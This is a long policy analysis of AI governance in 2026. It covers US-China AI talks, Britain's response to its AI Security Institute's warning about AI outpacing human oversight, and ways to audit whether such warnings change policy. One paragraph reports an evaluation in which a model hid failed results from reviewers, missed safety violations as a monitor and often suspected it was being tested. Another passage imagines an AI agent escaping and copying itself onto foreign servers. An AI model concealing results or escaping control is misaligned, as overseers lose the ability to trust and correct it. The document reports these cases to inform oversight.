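The record of the November talks is less reliable. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that after Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned such an agreement.

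| | Paris Call | US-China agreement, September | US-China talks, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| In writing | Shared evaluation methods, some publication, incident reporting in general terms, shutdown mechanisms, whistleblower channels | A dialogue and an incident channel | China's account that AI should stay under human control |
| Only reported | Nothing important | Nothing important | "Joint guardrails"; humans in military decisions |
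| Missing | Deadlines, risk limits and the two leading AI powers | A definition of an incident, and who must answer | A shared text on either reported point |

Officials should treat Bessent's account as a sign of what China might accept, not as a binding commitment. In November 2024, by contrast, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. That agreement covered much less, but either side can quote it to the other.

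The incident channel could be more useful than the dialogue if the two governments work out the details. When Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, they specified the cable route and the equipment at each end. An AI channel also needs a list of events that justify a call. If an AI agent escaped from an American developer and started copying itself onto Chinese servers, the official on duty would have to know whom to contact, and whether to admit where the agent came from before the engineers were certain. A channel also fails if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

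### Whether to wait for rivals

Many officials are reluctant to regulate before rivals agree to do the same. They argue that a national rule slows the country's own developers, so foreign ones eventually take the lead. The country then loses sales, military advantage and influence over international standards. Its citizens may not even be safer, because a foreign model can still harm them.

Safety rules differ in how much they reduce a country's lead in AI. Suppose its developers are six months ahead. A two-week test before each release would cut that lead once, to about five and a half months, provided that they kept working on the next model during the test. A rule that slowed their research by 10 per cent would cut the lead by 1.2 months every year, and it would disappear in five years. Fear of rivals is therefore a much stronger argument against a long pause than against testing or incident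 reports. It is hardly an argument against making hospitals improve their cyber security, since this protects patients from attacks made with any country's model.

The main reply is that countries need domestic rules and experts before they can reach a serious international agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a possible sequence. Governments would first require developers to report large training runs, protect their models from theft and share safety tests. They could then be reasonably sure that nobody was secretly training a dangerous model on their territory. An international agency could later align these national systems and check that they work, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to the most advanced chips.

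Belfield thinks this is feasible because many steps in the chip supply chain depend on only one to three companies, while each export-controlled nuclear good has between six and 59 manufacturers. The plan assumes that AI progress will keep requiring huge amounts of computing power, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms would weaken it. China could also build its own chips, which would make the threat less effective. Even if everything goes well, building the institutions may take years or decades.

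If the United States offered China a limit on some kind of AI training, it would currently have to rely largely on its own companies' word that they were complying, and Chinese negotiators would know this. Inspectors at home would make the offer more believable, and they would also know what to ask of China in return.

The protection of the ozone layer is an encouraging precedent. The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden restricted aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons in the late 1970s, about a decade before the Montreal Protocol committed other countries to wider cuts. But manufacturers could find substitutes for those chemicals, and no country expected a military advantage from making more of them, so governments should expect AI negotiations to be slower. In the meantime, they can adopt the cheaper domestic rules and set a date to compare them with what their rivals have done.

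## One case from start to finish: Britain's response to its institute's warning in November 2026

In late November 2026 Andy Burnham had to decide how much Britain should do alone about AI risk and how much to leave to international negotiation. The AI Security Institute had warned him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He published the warning the next day and called for a global agreement. The measures Downing Street announced alongside the warning put no new legal duties on the companies that build frontier models.

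### Before the letter

The government was preparing much of its answer before the institute wrote. In September Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham the same month to back the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, and that the government replied that this was not the right approach. In a letter to a Commons committee on 23 September, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

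MPs were also investigating. On 13 October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which scrutinises the business department, heard from former employees of AI companies and then from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The last witnesses were the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and senior officials from the Cabinet Office and the business department, as listed in the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). The committee published its findings on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's protection, including statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a "power to stop".

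On Friday 27 November attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. Officials took its online services down as a precaution. Payments continued, but people could not make a new claim or update an existing one online. The next day Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about what they were seeing in their research.

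### What the institute wrote

De Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the institute's director of research, signed the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated Sunday 29 November. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes its main claims. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development, but that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be good enough for much more capable systems. They therefore believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them.

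They were also highly uncertain how far the trend would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI with no people involved, a process called recursive self-improvement.

Some of the evidence came from the institute's own tests. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete by themselves had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 newer models had shortened the doubling time to under five months, and the strongest models since then were improving faster still. If models can complete one-hour tasks today, they could complete tasks of just under three hours in a year with an eight-month doubling time, and of more than five hours with a five-month doubling time.

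Other evidence came from the companies, and *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reported two of the figures. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Both figures suggest a rapid change in how the companies work, but neither measures how much faster the research went. OpenAI's figure measures the value of the computing its agents used, and agents can use a lot of computing on ideas that fail. Anthropic's figure depends on what its staff count as "leading" a piece of work.

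Faisal also gave results from the institute's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, the OpenAI model that took over the Zero Energy network. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of them, and in 51 per cent when testers also showed it the written reasoning. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses, which would be a serious problem for any company that relies on AI to monitor AI. The model suspected it was being tested in 85 per cent of runs, which makes any good behaviour less reassuring.

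All this is good evidence that models are getting better at hacking and that companies rely on them heavily for research. It is less direct evidence for the central worry in the letter, because faster progress on cyber tasks doesn't show that AI can design its own successor. De Zoete and Burnikell were therefore right to hedge repeatedly.

They ended by warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If so, ministers can't sensibly wait for proof. But the same argument would justify acting on almost any frightening possibility, so the institute should also name earlier signs that would raise or lower its concern. One could be the share of research that AI leads, if every company measured it the same way.

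### What Burnham told MPs

On the afternoon of Monday 30 November, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other Commons committees. He read out two passages from the AI Security Institute's letter and promised to publish it. Neither contained a request for a particular decision. Downing Street posted its own announcement at 3.14 p.m. and the institute's letter ten minutes later. That evening it added a two-page letter from the prime minister to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

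The institute's warning came to sound more certain as others repeated it. Burnham warned, without qualification, that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, attributed to the letter the claim that self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The transcript in the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) shows that those words were Burnham's own comment on the passage he had just read.

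He was also imprecise about the DWP attack. Within one answer, he first said that its speed and nature "does indicate" the use of AI tools, then said "we are confirming" it, though the investigation had barely begun. He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no numbers, and some of the rise could reflect victims getting better at recognising AI's involvement.

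Burnham then set out four principles, which Downing Street called guardrails:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency:** developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks:** outside experts can verify that developers are managing the risks. Burnham suggested to MPs that these experts might work inside the companies, an idea missing from the written announcement.
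- **AI for good:** developers build AI for uses such as science and medicine, and keep it away from "bad actors".

He wanted the G20 to agree on these in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency. He also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair.

### Who has to do what

The table sorts the measures in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The last column is partly inferred from the dates.

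| Measure | Whom it binds | Who acts next | Deadline | Probable origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four guardrails | Nobody | Other governments, if they agree | None | G20 preparations |
| AI Cabinet Committee | Ministers, once it makes a decision | Burnham | None announced | Unclear; the letter may have helped |
| Calls to company heads | Nobody | Burnham, who had yet to call Sam Altman of OpenAI | "In the coming days" | The first two calls came before the letter |
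| Request that companies be transparent, with an offer of independent testing | Nobody | Companies | None | Unclear |
| Proposed international standards | Nobody; they are for discussion | The institute | Before the G20 meets in Miami on 14–15 December | G20 preparations |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | G20 governments | Leaders' summit, November 2027 | September's G20 pledge |
| £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence | The government, as a spending plan | Departments | None given | The Budget, before the letter |
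| Investigation of the DWP attack, and a review of its lessons | Officials | DWP, for the review | None, though the investigation is "urgent" | The attack |
| Review of every department's cyber defences | Officials | Cabinet Secretary | None, though it is "rapid" | The attack |
| Amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Ministers, who would have to review whether the bill should cover government services | Ministers, then Parliament | None | The attack; the bill itself dates from 2025 |
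| National Cyber Action Plan | Depends on its contents | The government | 9 December | Already under way, to judge by the date |

The binding parts of the announcement apply only to the government. A developer that ignored all of it would break no rule, and the institute would still have no legal power to test the developer's models.

Only two items have a firm date within weeks, and the institute is responsible for one of them. Asking it to draft international standards makes some sense, because its staff know which tests work. But what developers should have to prove is a policy choice, and the institute would then be testing models against requirements it had written. The AI Taskforce or the new Cabinet committee should publicly endorse the standards, so that a minister has to defend them.

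The £500 million is the most substantial item, and adds to £200 million from the last Spending Review. It covers testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement gave no breakdown. The split matters because the last two purposes deal with people who misuse AI, while the letter was mainly about developers losing control of it. Better cyber security protects a hospital from criminals, but does little to help a company's staff understand a model that is designing the next one.

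### How much the letter changed

Burnham received the letter on Sunday and had four principles, a new committee and a press release ready by Monday afternoon. Officials can't have designed all of that overnight, so he probably knew roughly what the letter would say before it arrived. He told MPs that he had taken "considerable advice" and credited the institute, the companies and other leaders with shaping his announcement.

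The guardrails also closely resemble earlier work and may draw on it. Twelve days before, the MPs had included both independent checks and incident reporting in their list of gaps. Burnham left out the harder items on that list, including statutory access to models, liability and the power to stop.

The letter most clearly affected timing and publicity. It gave the prime minister a reason to speak that day and gave others a document to quote back at him. It may also have been the deciding factor in setting up a Cabinet committee. These effects were modest, but an institute that regularly briefs ministers will often have most of its influence before it writes anything down.

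Burnham's response was still impressively fast. He answered the institute in one day, while a US transportation secretary has 90 days to answer an accident investigator's recommendation. But he did so by choice, and a prime minister who found the same letter inconvenient could have kept it private, at least until somebody leaked it. The government also has not published a point-by-point reply that accepts or rejects each of the institute's claims.

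### The mandates in view

Public safety dominated the announcement. The institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Cabinet Secretary's review all served it.

Innovation was also well represented, mostly by Burnham. He spoke of AI's benefits for health research and productivity, and gave the Cabinet committee the job of unlocking AI's opportunities as well as managing it safely. Foreign affairs shaped nearly the whole plan, through the G20, though the foreign secretary had no visible part in it.

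Privacy came up only when Burnham reassured claimants that there was no evidence so far that anyone had taken their data, and competition didn't come up at all. The announcement named neither the Information Commissioner's Office nor the Competition and Markets Authority, though they may have given advice in private, and Downing Street didn't say who would sit on the Cabinet committee. Both regulators have an obvious interest in the guardrails. Quick incident reports may contain users' conversations. Burnham also wanted developers to "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors", which would mean checking customers' identities and letting somebody decide which firms deserve access. If the largest developers make that decision, they could use safety as a reason to shut out rivals.

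The companies had much more opportunity to make their case. Burnham had spoken to the leaders of two of them before the announcement and planned to call a third. MPs were already uneasy about such close ties. In September Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked how the government had assessed the conflict of interest when Matt Clifford took a senior job at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. The Cabinet committee could restore some balance by inviting both regulators to comment on the guardrails before ministers take them to Miami.

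### Reactions and a first refusal

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that the principles were "really good to hear". He then asked whether the companies would accept them, given that Anthropic had redacted much of METR's report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The prime minister replied that people in the companies were themselves worried about the acceleration and thought that "intervention is needed" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). That explained why they might welcome guardrails, but it didn't answer the question about disclosure.

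Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought the timetable could "shift dramatically", judging by Burnham's first four months in office. The Straits Times reported that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. The institute's figures support him. If the length of cyber tasks keeps doubling every five months, it will grow more than fivefold between the letter and the summit. On 2 December Narayan suggested that people open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" against cyber attacks. This is sensible advice that anyone can follow at once, but it moves some of the work of preparing from the government to the public.

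Anthropic gave Byrne a fuller answer on 4 December. He had written to the company on 27 November, two days before the institute's letter, to ask about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information, because these were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. She also mentioned that Amodei had just published five principles for AI safety laws, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

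Anthropic may have good reason for secrecy, but a speed limit is useless unless somebody outside the company can measure the speed. The refusal came four days after Burnham called for transparency and independent checks. Byrne's committee can formally demand papers, but it has little power to make an American company hand them over.

Ministers could instead ask Anthropic to show the institute the missing evidence in confidence. The institute could then tell Parliament whether it agreed with METR, without revealing any methods. If Anthropic also refused this, Burnham would have a strong argument for putting his second and third guardrails into British law before the G20 agrees to anything.

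## Judging whether the body works

Burnham answered the institute within a day, but one quick reply is weak evidence that the new arrangements work. An auditor who visits the AI Taskforce in 2028 will want to know how it handled dozens of findings, most of which no newspaper covered. The auditor can find out only if officials start keeping records now.

### Six measures

The table lists six numbers that an auditor could collect. "Recommendation" here includes any finding on which the institute has asked for a decision.

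| Measure | How to count it | How to game it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from finding to decision | Days from the institute's written finding until a named person decides whether to act | Call findings "drafts" so that the clock doesn't start | Let the institute set the start date, and include undecided cases |
| Recommendations answered | Share that get a written yes, no or partly within 30 days | Send a polite acknowledgement | Read a sample of the replies |
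| Recommendations carried out | Share of a given year's recommendations that officials have fully completed | Encourage easy recommendations, or count half-finished work | Report the most serious ones separately |
| Decisions with recorded dissent | Share of decisions whose file includes an objection from another mandate | Leave real objections in emails, or invite token ones | Ask the other departments and regulators what they objected to |
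| Staff turnover | Leavers in a year divided by average headcount | Hide the loss of specialists in a total for all staff | Count technical staff separately, and record where leavers go |
| Models tested before release | Share of new frontier models that the institute tested before the public could use them | Count a two-hour look as a test | Publish the days of access for each model |

There is no correct amount of recorded dissent. If no file contains an objection in a year, officials are probably keeping objections out, since officials with five different mandates rarely agree on everything. If every file contains one, people may be objecting out of habit.

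The number of models tested depends heavily on companies and foreign governments. The White House's 17-day interruption in September could have lowered Britain's figure through no fault of the Taskforce. The figure also doesn't capture all of the institute's influence. For example, Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software.

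Someone outside the body should check all six numbers. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, claimed tens of billions of dollars in savings on its "Wall of Receipts". Congress's auditors found that some of these savings never happened and that the unit could not substantiate others, as Robles (2026) reported in *DOGE took credit for savings that never happened, watchdog finds*.

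### How Congress's auditors follow up

Auditors at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) have a well-developed system for tracking their recommendations. At least once a year, they check what an agency has done about each one by interviewing officials, reading documents and searching the agency's databases. A senior executive reviews every recommendation they want to mark as implemented, and GAO doesn't give that status to recommendations that have been only partly implemented.

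By the end of fiscal 2025, agencies had fully implemented 77 per cent of the recommendations GAO made in fiscal 2020, according to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report*. The target for this five-year implementation rate was 80 per cent.

The apparent sharp rise in the rate, from 70 per cent the year before, doesn't show that agencies became more responsive. Until 2025 GAO allowed agencies four years, so the 2024 figure covered the same fiscal 2020 recommendations a year earlier. GAO disclosed the change and reasonably explained that agencies keep working on recommendations into the fifth year. An auditor should still ask for results under both the old and new methods whenever an organisation changes how it measures itself.

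Counting partial work would also make the results look better than they are. GAO separately tracks its recommendations on duplication and overlap between federal programmes. By March 2026, Congress and agencies had fully addressed 1,538 of 2,148, or 72 per cent, according to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*. Adding the 124 they had partly addressed raises the figure to 77 per cent.

A backlog of recommendations can shrink without much action. The number of Defense Department recommendations that GAO considered a priority fell from 79 in May 2025 to 53 in June 2026. The department implemented 17, while GAO removed the priority label from 16 others and added seven new ones, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026).

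An agency can also have a high implementation rate and still have many recommendations open. The Department of Veterans Affairs had a rate of 88 per cent, but TechTarget reported that 217 recommendations, 30 of them priorities, were still open in May 2026. The Defense Department's rate was 67 per cent, according to Legis1.

A counterpart body could copy most of this system, but it should not wait five years for results. GAO made 1,173 new recommendations in fiscal 2026 (GAO, 2026), and their implementation rate will not be available until 2031, when nobody will be using today's AI models. An auditor should check each year's AI recommendations after six, 12 and 24 months, and publish all three results.

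Some of GAO's other measures are much weaker. It reported that 98 per cent of its work reached Congress on time, but the figure comes from a survey that about 2 per cent of recipients answered. GAO received at least one reply for only about 8 per cent of the products it asked about. A similar body that surveys ministers about its briefings should publish the response rate next to the score.

### Why influence is hard to prove

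Even an honest implementation rate measures only whether something happened after the advice. The government might have done it anyway.

GAO tries to deal with this by requiring its staff to document a cause-and-effect link before they claim a benefit. One of its claims for 2025 concerns the Navy's new frigates. In May 2024 GAO reported that the Navy had started building the first one before finishing the design. That July GAO gave congressional staff a fact sheet on whether buying a seventh was feasible. In March 2025 Congress provided about $1 billion less than the Navy had asked for, the cost of one ship.

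The sequence is persuasive, but legislators might have refused to pay for a seventh ship even without any advice, because the first six were already badly delayed. For claims of $500 million or more, GAO has two more reviewers check the evidence. It calls them independent, though they are retired GAO employees it has rehired.

The effect of advice is even harder to measure when the advice prevents harm. GAO claimed $16.6 billion in savings for helping the Small Business Administration stop fraud in its pandemic loans, which it could estimate because the agency had records of the applications it turned down. If a hospital closes a security hole after a warning from an AI institute and no attack follows, there is no similar record to show whether the warning prevented an attack or nobody was planning one.

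An auditor can still learn a good deal by tracing a decision through its documents, which political scientists call process tracing. The auditor lists every plausible explanation for the decision, such as the institute's finding, an election promise, lobbying or a recent disaster, and then builds a timeline from drafts, emails, briefings and minutes. The auditor then looks for evidence that fits one explanation and not the others. If a measure was already in a draft from March, a finding in May can't have produced it, though it may have changed the details or the timing. If an unusual test threshold appears in the draft only after the institute proposed it in a finding, the finding probably had some effect.

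Interviews help fill the gaps, especially those with officials who opposed the decision and have no reason to exaggerate the institute's role. The auditor should then grade the finding's effect on the decision: it was necessary, changed the content, changed only the timing, or made no visible difference. On that scale, the institute's November letter mainly changed the timing of Burnham's announcement.

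An auditor can also compare similar findings that did and didn't lead to action. Suppose the auditor finds ten pairs, each matched for severity, strength of evidence and cost of the remedy. In eight pairs, the finding that led to action had gone to a named official and the other to a shared inbox. If the address made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance only about 5 per cent of the time, so the body should probably stop using the inbox.

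However, an auditor who checks ten unrelated differences between the pairs has about a 43 per cent chance of finding at least one this lopsided by luck. The auditor should therefore choose two or three likely causes before opening the files.

Sometimes a government rejects a recommendation and later adopts it, which helps show how much the advice mattered. American aviation regulators refused to require smoke detectors in cargo holds after a 1988 fire, but required them after the ValuJet crash. The investigators' advice hadn't changed, so the crash probably did more than the advice to bring about the rule.

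### An invented scorecard

Suppose a counterpart body with 40 staff reports on its second year, when the institute sent it 20 findings. All the figures are invented. The last column shows what an auditor found after reading the files.

| Measure | What the body reported | What the auditor found |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to decision | 24 days | 28 days, once the seven undecided findings are included |
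| Answered within 30 days | 18 of 20 (90%) | 13 of 20 (65%); five replies were only acknowledgements |
| Carried out after a year | 12 of 16 (75%) | 9 of 16 (56%); three were half-finished |
| Decisions with recorded dissent | 0 of 13 | 3 of 13; the privacy regulator had objected by email |
| Staff turnover | 4 of 40 (10%) | 3 of the 8 technical staff left (38%), two of them for AI developers |
| Models tested before release | 8 of 10 (80%) | 5 of 10 (50%) with at least a week of access |

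The body reported a mediocre year as a good one by counting generously each time, without making anything up.

The auditor then checks the most serious of the previous year's 16 recommendations. Four concerned dangers to life, and officials had carried out only one of them. This is the most important result in the audit, but it doesn't appear in any of the body's six numbers. The most likely explanation is that officials finished the easy recommendations first.

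The auditor should not combine the six numbers into one score, because good access to new models would then make up for an unanswered warning about hospitals. The auditor should pick the two worst problems, which here are the handling of serious recommendations and the loss of technical staff, and ask the responsible minister to explain both in public. The body can easily add the missing objections to the files.

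### Early signs of failure

A yearly audit may come too late, so legislators and the body's own managers should also watch for five common failures.

A body that stops acting on warnings usually starts by sending replies that contain no decision. The age of the oldest unresolved finding is a better early sign of this than the average delay, because officials can keep the average low by dealing quickly with easy cases. Another sign is that the institute's scientists stop volunteering advice, as people tend to do when they think nobody reads it.

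An auditor can often tell from the dates when officials have chosen research to suit a policy. If a minister announces a scheme in June and the body commissions a study of its benefits in July, the study can't have informed the choice. The auditor can also list the questions the body commissioned and those the institute proposed but the body turned down. It would be a bad sign if the rejected questions all threatened the same policy.

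Regulatory capture is harder to notice because it need not involve bribery. Carvão and colleagues trace the theory to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that companies with a lot at stake will influence rules more than members of the public who each have little at stake. They add that capture often works through companies' greater expertise, their power to set the agenda, and the movement of people between government and industry. Early signs include many meetings with developers but few with hospitals or small firms, and findings that become milder after a developer has read the draft. The body should keep both versions of every such finding.

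One mandate can unintentionally crowd out the others. To check for this, an auditor could score the body's decisions every year with a tool built by Carvão and colleagues, which measures how strongly a policy's text emphasises each of five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. The tool doesn't measure a policy's effects, so a policy could score well on privacy without protecting it. The researchers also warn that commercial chatbots give varying scores depending on the prompt, so the auditor shouldn't simply ask one.

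Slipping deadlines are the first sign of repeated reorganisation. In May 2026 Emran Mian, the senior civil servant at DSIT, gave the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee new dates for five of its recommendations, and blamed limited resources and restructuring (Mian, 2026, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*). Two months later, Burnham abolished the department. Every recommendation should therefore have a named owner, and a minister who reorganises a department should have to publish the list of new owners the same day.

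### The Office of Technology Assessment

A body can also do respectable work and lose its funding because too few politicians think they need it. In October 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give legislators early warning of the good and bad effects of new technology. Members of both parties were tired of depending on the president's experts, and one congressman complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive agencies.

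The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* reports that a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, set the office's policies. Committee chairs requested most of its studies. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $21 million in 1995, when it was limited to 143 employees and relied heavily on contractors. In just over two decades it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, on subjects from energy to missile defence.

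Critics had three main complaints:

- **Slowness.** A study could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that reports too often arrived after Congress had made its decisions.
- **Bias.** Republicans objected strongly to a 1984 study that doubted President Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles. The OTA's director had three outside analysts review the study, and they supported it, but the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, described the analysts as unsympathetic to missile defence.
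- **Duplication.** Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for its budget, accepted that the OTA had done good work but argued that other agencies could do the same.

The central argument for closing the OTA in 1995, when a new Republican majority was looking for cuts, was that it duplicated other work. Closing it saved about $22 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995). Supporters proposed moving a smaller version into the Congressional Research Service, but the final law did not include this.

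Other agencies may have been able to do the OTA's work, but for many years after it closed they mostly didn't, which counts against the claim that it duplicated theirs. Congress turned to the National Academies, a group of independent scientific bodies, but its use of them soon fell back to the earlier level. GAO began a trial of technology assessment in 2002 with up to $500,000, but had produced only 16 assessments by 2019. That year it set up a larger science team, which it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140.

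Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, and could reopen the office by funding it. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget included none.

The OTA also had trouble proving its worth. It deliberately set out options without recommending one, which helped it look neutral but meant that nobody could measure its influence by counting the recommendations Congress had followed. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* noted that the OTA's reports occasionally had a clear, identifiable impact, but a body that can show such an impact only occasionally is an easy target for cuts.

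Better figures might have helped, but they don't guarantee that a body will survive. GAO reported financial benefits of $68 for every dollar Congress spent on it in 2025, yet its budget for the next year paid for about 200 fewer staff. A counterpart body probably needs a record of results and regular users in more than one party. It could give opposition legislators the same technical briefings as ministers, except for secret material. When a full study would take a year, it could publish a two-page answer within weeks.

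### Audits and reviews so far

British auditors and MPs seem to have examined how government uses AI more closely than whether the AI Security Institute's findings change policy. In May 2026, the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, published a good-practice guide for organisations using AI, according to its *Cross-government* list of work. The guide is not an audit, though it can help a department buy a chatbot sensibly.

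The Public Accounts Committee has gone further by following up its report on the use of AI in government. The correspondence that the Public Accounts Committee (2026) received gives an old and a new date for each delayed recommendation. A framework for buying AI, due in January 2026, moved to September. An update on digital skills, due in March, arrived on 11 May. Anyone can see from these dates what is late and by how much, and the AI Taskforce should publish the same information for the institute's findings.

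The Treasury Committee's exchange with the National Cyber Security Centre about frontier models is a rare case in which the response time can be measured. The committee wrote on 25 June 2026 (Treasury Committee, *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre*, 2026). The centre replied 21 days later, on 16 July, but the public couldn't read the reply until 2 September (Treasury Committee, *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair*, 2026). An auditor should record both delays, because outsiders can't challenge a weak answer until they can read it.

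The most direct parliamentary review is the business committee's November report, which identifies ten gaps in Britain's protection. By convention, the government replies to such reports within two months, so an answer is due around 18 January 2027. MPs can then test the new arrangements by checking whether the government has accepted or rejected each of the ten points, said who is responsible and given a date.

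The National Audit Office could then examine the Taskforce after its second year. It could establish whether ministers had received the institute's warnings, how long they took to decide and whether officials did what ministers had promised. By law it may not question the merits of ministers' policy aims, so MPs would have to judge whether ministers had accepted too much risk from AI.
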